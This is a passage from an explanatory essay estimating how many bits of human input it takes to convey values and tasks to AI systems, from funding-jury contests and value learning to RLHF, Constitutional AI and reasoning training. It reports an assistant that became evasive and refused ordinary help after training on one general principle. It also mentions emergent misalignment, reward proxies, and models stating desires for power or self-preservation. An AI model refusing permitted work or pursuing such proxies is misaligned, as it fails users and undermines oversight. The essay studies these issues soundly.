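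*Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes cruder versions of this. One team had ChatGPT and Grok make small changes to a list and kept those that improved the score. Another entrant's score improved from 1.54 to 0.19 in 22 days, but the last nineteen submissions improved it by only 0.013. A third made more than 50 submissions, most of them stuck near 0.27, and concluded that a handful of scores could not determine thousands of weights.

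About a week before the contest closed, the organisers published the 162 jury weights. According to the entrant who had reached 0.19, some people had opened several accounts to get more submissions, and the release was meant to remove their advantage. Entrants could now copy the published weights. One entrant, Anas, reported an error of about 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰, which he attributed to the organisers' rounding of the weights, and others scored 0.0000. The entrant who had spent a month improving his list called the leaderboard a "one-bit signal", because it now showed only whether someone had pasted in the published weights.

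A perfect score gave no information about the other 3,515 weights. An entrant called bobs submitted three models that all scored 0.0000, yet their correlations with one another on those weights were between 0.43 and 0.66. When he trained the models on two of the three public projects and tested them on the third, the errors ranged from 1.10 to 1.98, where 2 is the worst possible. An even split had an error of 1.54, in the middle of that range.

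The leaderboard was a proxy for agreement with the jury on all 83 projects. At first a lower score probably did mean a better list, but after hundreds of submissions it mostly meant that an entrant had found out more about three projects. The problem began when the first entrant used a score to decide what to submit next, and publishing the answers made it obvious. The usual protection is a second set of jury answers that nobody sees until the end, and entrants expected one to decide the final ranking.

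Ash, the entrant stuck near 0.27, then built a more careful model that counted how many files in each project used each library. The model's error was about 0.36 on the projects used to fit it and 0.38 on a project left out, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But Anas's calculations imply that the list the AI system had filled in for maintainers would have had an error of about 0.35 without any changes. These numbers cannot show whether that list was close to the jury's answers because it was good or because the jurors had started from it.

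Gitcoin had already run a test for its previous funding round in which entrants could not probe or copy the answer, because it did not exist yet. In the spring of 2025, before donations opened, model builders had 36 hours to predict how $1.5 million would be divided. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best of 11 entries had an error of 0.016 and the worst 0.034, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. However, the outcome of a funding round depends on popularity and past donations as well as on careful judgement of each project's worth.

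### Too few bits or too few good ones

The jury in the first trial gave enough answers to rank its 45 projects, but the answers were not reliable enough. Ranking 45 items takes log₂(45!), or about 186 bits. Gasquez's notes cite a theoretical result that the number of comparisons needed to rank n items grows as n log n, if the comparisons connect the items well. For 45 projects n log₂ n is about 250, though errors multiply the number needed. The jury gave about 650 answers, but their choices of which project in a pair ranked higher carried only 0.15 to 0.2 bits each, or 100 to 130 bits in total. If each juror had been right nine times in ten, the 650 answers could have carried up to about 345 bits. The multiples add some information, but jurors were least consistent about them.

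Distilled human judgement needs less from the jury than a full ranking does, because the jury's answers only have to identify the best of the submitted lists. Picking one of 30 entries takes five bits. By the worst-case formula that gave 530 answers for 1,000 lists, measuring the error rates of 30 lists to within 0.1 takes about 355 randomly chosen answers. Jurors who are wrong 28% of the time shrink the measured differences between lists by more than half, which raises the requirement fivefold, to about 1,770. The organisers held back about 220 answers, which is about an eighth of that number and would have been somewhat too few even with accurate jurors. A real contest can need fewer answers than the worst case, but luck could easily have decided the final order of entries with similar scores.

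The GG24 jury also made too few judgements. The organisers needed 98 project weights, 98 originality scores and 3,677 dependency weights, or about 3,900 numbers. Their progress report counted about 490 judgements, including 200 comparing projects and 240 on dependencies. The same n log n estimate gives about 650 comparisons for the projects and more than 20,000 for the dependencies. The judgements came from maintainers Mehta could persuade to sit down with him, not from a random sample, and three people then decided which to accept. Traders had placed only $1,500 of trades at the time of the report, so most of the final weights were likely to stay close to the AI model's opening prices.

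The thin trading may also weaken the market's defence against manipulation. The organisers argue that a project that buys its own tokens at too high a price will lose money to better-informed traders. Gasquez replies that a project might still gain by buying at the last minute, because the price also determines its grant. In a $350,000 round, each percentage point of weight is worth $3,500 to the project, more than twice the total that traders had placed.

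Correcting an AI system's list may be a better use of a juror's time than comparing pairs. If every set of five entries in a list of 70 were equally likely to need changing, a maintainer's choice of which five to change would carry about 23 bits, not counting the new values. That is as much information as 120 to 160 of the jury's paired comparisons provide. The figure assumes that the maintainer examined all 70 entries, but someone who changes only five may not have looked at the other 65.

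## Describing human values in full and pointing to values an AI has learned

Deep Funding's jurors divided money among a fixed list of projects, so nobody had to tell the AI systems what people care about in general. An AI system that acts more freely will face choices that no list covers, and its instructions must somehow convey how people would judge them. Estimates of the length needed range from one sentence to a library. Much of the difference arises because some writers count a full description of human values, while others count only a pointer, a short message that picks out something the receiver already represents.

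### A wish as long as a morality

The best-known argument that human values take a long message to describe comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. He imagines a machine called the Outcome Pump that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The machine does not take instructions in English, so the owner holds up the mother's photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. This outcome scores very well because it moves her far from the centre.

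If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added rule leaves other bad outcomes possible. People normally reject a plan by picturing the result and disliking it, and the owner is trying to write down all of those reactions in advance. Yudkowsky describes the wish turning into a giant lookup table of the owner's judgements on every possible course of events. Those judgements cover much more than the mother's survival. The owner also wants her unburned and untraumatised, and would accept the death of the family dog to save her but would still rather the dog lived.

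Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The brain is finite, so some finite message would describe all of a person's judgements, but he sees no reason to expect that message to be small. He does not estimate its length.

Yudkowsky's essay is about the length of a full description of human values, because the Outcome Pump knows nothing about people. Most entries in the lookup table would make no difference to any particular rescue. But Yudkowsky argues that nobody can predict which of their values the machine's route will involve, especially when the wish is longer-term or wider in range than a rescue. How much this matters depends on how many routes the machine can take. For example, a device that could only call the fire brigade or do nothing would need only one bit of human choice to steer it.

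### Estimates of the length

A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, has tried to estimate how much data it would take to describe human values. The high estimate is 100 gigabytes, or perhaps a terabyte with many illustrations, for a library covering 100 subjects, such as medicine, ergonomics and ecology, with 100 books of 1,000 pages on each. The low estimate, about 100 megabytes, is based on what zookeepers do, which is to keep animals alive without a complete account of what the animals want. Ten long books on keeping a species and ten on veterinary medicine might teach a capable AI system to do the same.

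These figures measure storage. At 3,000 characters a page and Shannon's round figure of one bit per character, the 10,000 books hold about 30 billion bits and the 20 books about 60 million.

The low estimate is also for a low standard of living, about that of zoo animals, which people would not enjoy. The contributor offers it only as a survivable starting point from which an AI system could improve by listening to complaints. The system must therefore already be trying to learn what people want, and be cautious until it has. The contributor also assumes that the system can consult a language model that predicts people's reactions, and does not include the size of that model in the estimate.

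One proposed upper limit on the information needed to describe human values is based on the human genome. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each is six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A receiver with enough computing power could simulate people from their DNA and study what they come to value. Adding the genomes of food crops and some facts about the Earth brings the total to about ten gigabytes. The proposal relies on a hypothetical quantum computer that simulates every atom in a human body, so it is of little help in estimating the length of a message that a real AI system could use.

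The genome also leaves out what people learn. A commenter on Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post about how hard values are to infer, argues that a brain with simple built-in rewards can learn complicated values from complicated data, just as an AI system with a simple training objective can. The length of the reward function therefore does not limit the length of the values. For example, two people with nearly identical DNA may keep different religious fasts because they grew up in different homes.

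The same commenter notes that, with unlimited computing power, a few bits might be enough after all, because simple physical laws produced both the genome and the experience. The message would still have to specify where in the universe to look. The number of bits therefore depends on how much computation the receiver can use to unpack the message, as well as on what it already knows.

### Pointing to what the receiver knows

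If the receiver already has the 20 books, people need to send only the titles. Choosing 20 titles from a library of 100 million takes about 470 bits, compared with 60 million for the text of the books. Choosing 10,000 titles takes about 147,000 bits. A few hundred bits can therefore point the receiver to a great deal of guidance about people, if the receiver understands the books and acts on them.

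Yudkowsky's essay contains an even shorter message. He writes that a person can safely say to one kind of genie, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." That sentence has 43 characters, or about 40 bits. The wish is safe because the genie shares all of the person's standards of judgement, and Yudkowsky adds that with such a genie there is no need to wish at all. Somebody must already have given the genie the whole morality and the motivation to follow it.

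People might be able to leave some of that work to the AI system. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes a page from Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI safety. The page describes a rule that would output human values after the system had considered all the available evidence. Such a rule could plausibly be much shorter than a full description of those values. But according to the page, as of 2017 critics had immediately found fatal flaws in every formal proposal for such a rule.

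A pointer works only if the receiver has the concept it points to. There is reason to expect this if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, meaning that the world has regularities any capable learner will find useful, so different minds arrive at roughly the same concepts. For example, two children who learn the word "tree" from different trees will agree about most new ones, and each needs only a few examples. If "what people value" is a concept of this kind, a few words or examples could also pick it out in an AI system.

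Abbeel and Ng (2004) suggest in a footnote to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that drivers may really be trying to maximise their "personal happiness". This is easy to say in English but hard to express as a function of the car's situation that a learning program can use. Their program had no concept of happiness for the words to refer to, whereas a language model trained on a large part of the internet very probably has one.

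The hypothesis is most convincing for physical things. Predicting how a forest will grow is very hard without the concept of a tree. It is less clear that predicting people's behaviour requires separating what they value from the mistakes they make.

### The argument that values have few dimensions

Zarncke argues that human values are learnable because they vary in only a few ways. On his account, evolution passed motivation through a few narrow channels, so that tiny genetic changes could alter behaviour locally. People's values would then be inconsistent for the same reason that a heavily compressed photograph is blurred. Zarncke takes this inconsistency as a sign that there is less to learn, whereas many writers see it as an obstacle to aligning AI with human values. He says he is confident in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers.

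The numbers come from a theorem by Abbeel and Ng. Their program records an expert performing a task, such as driving. They assume that the expert's reward in each situation is a weighted sum of k known features, such as whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The weights are unknown. The program measures how much of each feature the expert's behaviour produces on average, then searches for a way of acting that produces the same averages. If the averages match, the total reward matches too, whatever the weights are.

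The theorem says how many demonstrations, m, are enough for the program's total reward to be within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

The discount factor γ sets how much the future counts. At 0.9 it means looking about ten steps ahead, and at 0.99 about 100. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ten features, the first part of the formula is 20/0.0001, or 200,000. The logarithm of 400 is about 6, so the formula gives about 1.2 million demonstrations. With 1,000 features it gives 212 million, and raising γ to 0.99 as well gives 21 billion. Zarncke concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless, but that having few dimensions would cut the number by a factor of about 200 (the formula gives 177 for ten features instead of 1,000).

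The theorem does not support that conclusion, because it gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient and does not show that fewer would fail. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, later proved a similar guarantee with far fewer demonstrations when there are many features. In their formula, k appears only inside the logarithm:

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

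Here ε′ is at most a third of ε. The table uses exactly a third, which ignores other sources of error.

| Features | Steps ahead | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 212 million | 1.9 million |
| 10 | about 100 | 120 million | 108 million |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 21 billion | 191 million |

With the second formula, a hundred times as many features require less than twice as many demonstrations. After discussing it with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believe the improvement also applies to the earlier program. If so, the number of dimensions matters much less than Zarncke supposes.

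The tolerance of 0.1 is also stricter than the 10% Zarncke describes. When γ is 0.9, rewards of up to 1 per step can add up to 10, so 0.1 is only 1% of the maximum. Setting the tolerance to 10% of the maximum reduces the first figure in the table from 1.2 million to about 12,000 and makes it the same for both horizons.

The formulas also assume that the features are already defined. A program that receives "has just hit another car" as an input does not have to learn what a collision is. In the terms used for sonnets, the features are the codebook and the weights are the short message. Ten weights, each accurate to two decimal places, take about 66 bits, and 1,000 take about 6,600. These counts exclude the features, each of which might be as complicated as "fairness", so values could have only ten dimensions and still need a very long description. If the list of features leaves out something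 the expert cares about, the program can do worse than the expert by an amount that grows with the missing reward.

Zarncke proposes a test that would bypass these theorems, in which researchers train a model to predict people's choices from a growing number of comparisons between pairs of options. If values have about ten dimensions, he expects the predictions to improve much more slowly after about 150 comparisons. Such a slowdown would show that people's choices in the test vary in few ways, but the test could cover only the kinds of choice the researchers thought to include.

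### A direction for "elephant"

Research on the inside of language models seems at first to support Zarncke. A model processes text by passing a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and researchers call a particular pattern of change in those numbers a direction. One commenter on Zarncke's post points to work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct starts to behave badly elsewhere. The commenter says the models have a concept of "general evil" that connects writing bad code with giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler, and that one or a few directions often control it. The commenter infers that a very small part of the model's internal space underlies its understanding of morality.

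Zarncke cites similar findings about training on human preferences. *Alignment is Localized* reproduced nearly all of the training's effect with four components that held about 15% of the total variance. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* divides a model's preferences into 2,048 components, ordered by how much variation each explains. Among the first 100, most of those that performed well were in the first 40.

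Another commenter objected that a direction does not describe the concept it represents. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number works in the model because the rest of the model already contains information about elephants. Similarly, a direction for goodness records a situation's score on a scale the model has already learned.

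The first commenter largely accepted this and suggested looking for the description in the model's weights, which determine what the direction affects. A model with eight billion weights, stored at eight bits each, holds 64 billion bits. Its idea of goodness must take up less space than that, because the same weights store everything else the model knows. Nobody in the discussion could say what fraction of the weights deals with goodness.

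The findings are still good evidence that pointers can be short. Bad code contains almost no information about Hitler, yet training a model on it changes what the model writes about him. The training could do that only by selecting something the model had already learned from other text. The commenter hopes that good behavior trained in several areas could spread in the same way.

These results also show how easily a short message can select the wrong thing. The examples of bad code in the training data did not specify whether the model should generalise to "write worse programs" or to "be evil". The finding that a concept affects behaviour widely does not show that it matches the human concept in unfamiliar situations.

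### Why behaviour does not fix preferences

An AI system could instead try to learn values by watching what people do, but people often act against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that observing behaviour is not enough to tell people's preferences from their mistakes, even with a rule that favours simple explanations.

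Mindermann and Armstrong model a person's behaviour as π = p(R), where the reward function R scores each action in each situation and the planner p turns those scores into behaviour, including every bias and lapse. They assume an observer who already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and ask whether the observer can work out R.

Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and produces the observed behaviour. Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair p and R. They show that at least three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

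- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. R gives 1 to every action they take and 0 to every other action.
- The person always chooses the worst available action, and R gives −1 to every action they take.

The proof starts with the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour π. A few extra instructions can apply the planner to the reward to produce π, and a few more can turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. In a reasonable programming language, each absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest one.

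Reversing a reward causes a similar problem. If a planner and a reward R produce the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses its reward before using it. The two reversals cancel and add very little to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and individuals. In one experiment, some participants changed their minds about the rational choice after the researchers argued for it.

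If the conjecture is right, the gap can be measured in bits. A standard preference for simplicity halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit of length. If the realistic explanation is 1,000 bits longer than an absurd one, it starts out 2^1000 times less probable. More observation can't close the gap, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. The 1,000 bits have to come from normative assumptions, Mindermann and Armstrong's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

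*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes an auction in which a person bids more for milk chocolate than for dark, and more after hearing a high number than after hearing a low one. The number may bias the person, or the person may enjoy naming a price close to it. The person may prefer milk chocolate, or may prefer dark but be swayed by the auctioneer's description of milk as "sweet" and dark as "sour". In that case, the words may bias the person, or the person may enjoy chocolate more when it has a pleasant description. The two explanations of the number's effect and three of the chocolate's make six combinations that all fit the same bids. Choosing among them takes 2.6 bits of information that the bids do not contain.

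An experimenter could let the bidder choose the number and see whether the choice fits a bias or a preference. Armstrong replies that this helps only if the experimenter already assumes that people want money and pursue it fairly efficiently. Without such assumptions, the experimenter can always explain the new behaviour by attributing another odd preference to the bidder.

People would not necessarily have to write out all the assumptions. Armstrong has suggested that a system which understands human concepts might need only an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. That instruction takes about 80 bits, plus enough to identify the collection. It would not settle what to do where psychologists disagree about whether something is a bias. Language models have also been trained on many remarks such as "I shouldn't have said that", which show what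 the speaker regards as a mistake. Treating such remarks as honest reports is itself a normative assumption, but a short one.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had already solved much of one problem that MIRI considered hard. He separates three things an AI system might do: understand human values, give people a usable function that scores outcomes by those values, and care about those values itself. A system that understands human values could still lie about them or say nothing, so the first does not guarantee the second.

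Barnett says MIRI's writers never doubted that an advanced AI system would understand people, but expected the scoring function to be hard to obtain. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant. Barnett expected later models to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person, so developers could ask them. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

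Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He was concerned with how much had to go into the system's preferences, and said the complexity of human wishes made this harder and more dangerous than inserting a single bit. In May 2024 he added a note to his essay on wishes, explaining that the machine in it was not an AI system and that he had meant to show how complex a superintelligence's preferences would have to be.

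One commenter tried to state the disagreement in bits, describing Barnett's side as the view that a short piece of code can now tell a system to call GPT and ask it what is good. Another replied that a program to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody would think it solved the problem. Others thought this comparison was unfair because a person on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the context, while a language model inside the system could follow its reasoning and advise on every decision.

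Barnett's evidence supports his claim about scoring outcomes better than it supports optimism about the whole problem. A commenter on his post pointed out that the relevant length of an objective is its description length given what the system already knows. On that measure, "do what people value" is short, but so are "do what people say they value" and "do what gets a high rating". Training favours whichever of these fits the training examples and is easiest to learn.

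A few bits would be enough to choose among three such objectives, but only if the examples include cases in which the objectives lead to different behaviour. If human reviewers judged every training example correctly, pleasing the reviewers and doing good work would lead to the same behaviour, so even a million examples would contain no information about which of the two the system had learned.

Some arguments in the dispute do not depend on how complex values are. Suppose developers had no influence over an AI system's goals, and training in effect picked them at random from all descriptions of a given length. A particular set of values that took 300 bits to describe would have a 2^−300 chance of being picked. That chance is already negligible, so it would make little practical difference if the description took 30 billion bits instead. The length of the description therefore matters mainly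 to someone who can influence some of the bits but not all of them.

People also disagree about whether knowledge and motivation are separate inside a language model. Yudkowsky sharply distinguishes a system's predictions from its preferences, and he does not want a model's predictions of human moral discussion to govern a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as having little impact and accepting correction. He thinks the training text does not contain these as values because people do not hold them, though a commenter replied that people often write about such ideas.

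Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thinks that current models do care about people's preferences. He thinks the unsolved problem is making a powerful system care robustly, so that it has no competing goals, generalises correctly to new situations and keeps caring when it pursues its goals much harder. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users could not trick into breaking their rules, without separate input and output filters.

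Stephen McAleese sees no clear boundary between what a model predicts and what it prefers. He notes that when developers train a network to predict which of two answers people will choose, they start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The network should begin with everything the language model had learned, so people's choices only have to teach it how much honesty or cruelty should count, not what each is.

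## How much human input training and instruction have taken

In several experiments where people taught an AI system a task or a way of behaving, their recorded input ranged from a few hundred bits to millions. The earliest system had no pretrained model, so it had no human concepts that a short message could refer to.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a rule to score them. A person repeatedly chose between two video clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward from those choices. Reinforcement learning adjusted the robot's movements by trial and error to earn more of that reward. All three steps ran at the same time, so the person always had recent behaviour to judge. After 900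 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two options have equal total rewards, the predicted chance that a person picks either one is 50%. If one leads by 2, the predicted chance that the person picks it is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Even an obvious comparison then has a 5% chance of a wrong answer and carries about 0.71 bits, so 900 comparisons carry roughly 640 bits at most.

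The robot found the forces its joints have to apply at each moment by trying movements in the simulator, which took no human time. The bits of human input did not specify those forces, and people judged less than 1% of the robot's experience.

The number of comparisons needed depended heavily on the task. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 were enough to nearly match training on the true score. Atari video games took 5,500 and gave mixed results. When trained on human answers, the program never learned to pass the first level of Qbert.

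The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start of training and got poor results, even though the answers came automatically from the game's true score and so contained no human mistakes. On Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. The early clips had not shown this behaviour, and no later comparisons corrected it.

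A better learner can also need fewer answers. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that a robot of the same type learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. The reward network's scores could depend on what the robot had already done, including how many times it had turned. A network that scored each moment separately failed to teach the double flip.

### From 98,000 comparisons to 1,000 examples

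Developers have used many more human judgements to train assistants that must follow whatever instructions users give. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained assistants at the AI company Anthropic partly on 97,706 comparisons in which people marked the more helpful of two replies. These comparisons carry at most about 98,000 bits.

In the same year, Zhou and colleagues argued that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a pretrained language model into a strong assistant, which they called LIMA. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

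A thousand examples can contain more bits than 98,000 comparisons because each example is much longer. If each one ran to 300 words, it would hold about 1,650 bits at one bit per character, and the whole set would hold about 1.65 million. Most of those bits would cover things the model could already predict, so the set's length is a poor measure of how much the model learned from it.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis found that models keep improving well beyond a few examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026) argue that the two sides lacked a common measure. As that measure, they propose the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the pretrained model. This is a conditional description length, except that the program has to reach a score instead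 of reproducing a particular text.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and measured them, which gives an upper limit on its length. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples, and some contained a small set of extra parameters for the model. The researchers used the model to compress the prompts and examples, so text the model could predict well took few bits. They did not count standard software libraries toward program length.

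A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model, from under 30% to 72.2% on grade-school maths problems. At one bit per character, that is about 800 words. A program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. But the maths model needed about 1.2 million bits to reach 78.4%, some 275 times as many for six more percentage points. The best scores on instruction following took slightly more than 10 million bits. Short messages therefore brought out most of the ability, as Zhou and colleagues claimed, but the rest took far more bits, as the critics said.

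### One principle against a list

Kundu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn good conduct from a principle that amounts to "do what's best for humanity", which is about 27 bits of text. They used a method called Constitutional AI, in which an AI system makes most of the judgements:

1. A language model writes questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as stating a desire for power.
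2. A partly trained assistant writes two replies to each question.
3. A pretrained model reads both replies together with a written principle and picks the better one.
4. These choices train a scoring model.
5. Reinforcement learning trains an assistant to get high scores.

The principle was longer in practice. The researchers wrote nine versions of it as questions, such as which reply is less of a threat to humanity, and drew one at random for each judgement. Together the questions contain about 160 words, or 900 bits. For comparison, the researchers also wrote four specific principles against each of five traits, including a stated desire for power and for self-preservation.

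The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones at spotting most of these traits. It also detected ordinary harmful replies better than a scoring model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harm. It fell behind on replies in which an AI system insists on having its own identity, where it favoured the intended reply nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity.

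An assistant trained only on the general principle also became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. It told people to consult human experts and offered to help with "basic informational tasks" instead. Adding the 97,706 human comparisons about helpfulness prevented this. The assistant that did well on both helpfulness and harmlessness was therefore trained on up to 98,000 bits of human judgement as well as the 900-bit principle. It also started from a model that had learned from human feedback, and its training used about 180,000 requests for help that people had written.

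The experiment also measured how a model fills in what a principle leaves out. The researchers showed the trained assistants statements from more than 100 sets, such as "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", and asked whether they would say them. The assistants trained on the general principle answered "No" to almost everything, including opposite opinions, and explained that AI systems should leave such questions to people. An assistant trained on the same human helpfulness data but an older list of principles about harm did express views. None of the nine questions mentions political opinions, so the "No" answers came from the model's own interpretation of what is best for humanity.

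Staying neutral on immigration may be reasonable, but the people who wrote the principle did not choose it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that a model interprets such a principle through its training data and may favour the perspectives that appear there most often. Developers may find this bias hard to detect before they release the model. Kundu and colleagues similarly warn that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model.

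### Why developers write long documents

Anthropic now uses a much longer text. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. *Anthropic is Reading Asimov* gives its length as 23,000 words. At one bit per character, that is about 127,000 bits, or between 76,000 and 164,000 on Shannon's limits. It is more than 400 times as long as a 300-bit message. (OpenAI publishes a document of the same kind, called the Model Spec.)

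Developers also give a model standing instructions when it is in use. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, counts more than 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) in the constitution, over ten times the length of the published instructions for Claude Opus 4.5. So those instructions are about 13,000 bits long.

The length partly reflects a problem with rules. Anthropic's first constitution, published in 2023, was a list of principles, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply it to new situations. A rule covers only the cases its author thought of, while a general principle covers every case but leaves the model to interpret it. Explaining the reasons behind a rule can help with both problems, but it makes the document longer.

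A company also makes many decisions that knowledge of human values cannot settle, such as whether its assistant should give political opinions. Such a decision may contain only one bit, but the constitution also has to describe the question. If that takes 55 words, or 300 bits, the 23,000-word constitution has room for about 420 decisions. Buterin's few hundred bits are for a single task, so this length is not surprising for a general assistant.

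Some of the text is repetition, which can be useful. Kundu and colleagues used nine versions of one principle because earlier work had found that several principles gave more reliable results than one. *C3AI* (2025) describes selecting the 15 most informative, reliable and important of 58 principles from Anthropic. Developers have little reason to cut the rest, since extra pages cost almost nothing compared with training.

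The length in words also overstates how much people contributed. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models as authors, so people did not write every word. A model trained on much moral philosophy could also predict much of what the document contains. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed their prompts with the model itself, and the same method could show how many of the 127,000 bits Claude could not have predicted.

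### About one bit per attempt

Developers now train models to reason by giving them problems with known answers and rewarding correct solutions. A solution can run to thousands of words, but the reward depends only on whether it is right. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* therefore assumes that each attempt gives the model about one bit. In supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce a text, each token of the text can give it some information.

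The company trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which makes 320,000 bits if each attempt supplies one bit. It compared changing all the model's parameters with training a small added adapter and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Training the smallest adapter, which had three million parameters, worked as well as training the full model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made 5.3 million attempts during training, or 5.3 million bits on the same assumption.

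These figures are upper limits. If the model solves one problem in ten, for example, each reward carries only 0.47 bits.

Only part of this information comes from people. In the maths experiment, they supplied the problems and the answers. If an answer takes ten bits to write, 10,000 answers hold 100,000 bits, and the model could not learn more than that about the answers however much it practised. The remaining bits record which of the model's own methods worked, and the model could get more of them by making more attempts.

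That may explain how researchers have managed to train on so few problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) cuts the training set to a single problem. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem also improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine subjects worked better still. Both beat larger training sets on several tests.

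A 100-word problem contains about 550 bits, and a maths problem contains no chemistry, so the model must have learned its chemistry earlier. The training made it use that knowledge more effectively. The essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates how much pretraining contributes. It assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text. By these rough figures, the rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero contain less than a five-millionth as many bits as GPT-4 can store.

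### Half a million lines of code

A large software project shows another place the missing bits can come from. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, where programmers release memory by hand and sometimes get it wrong. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days while he supervised. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Claude model.

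To rewrite Bun in Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. If he had typed 40 words a minute without stopping, his side of the discussion would have come to about 40,000 bits. The prompt "Rewrite Bun in Rust. Don't make any mistakes.", which he mentions as an example of what he did not do, is about 45 bits. Sumner also read the output and corrected the process for most of the 11 days.

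At 30 characters a line and one bit per character, the old program's 535,496 lines hold about 16 million bits, or 400 times as many as that generous estimate for the discussion. The old program specified nearly everything the new one had to do. Bun also had a test suite that worked with either language. On one Linux system it ran about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million individual checks.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, up to 64 copies of Claude wrote the new code in about two days, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 hours more. Sumner says that none of the code worked at that first stage, when the writing finished. Claude then repeatedly ran the tests and fixed what failed. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The compiler and the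 tests provided corrections that a person would otherwise have had to make.

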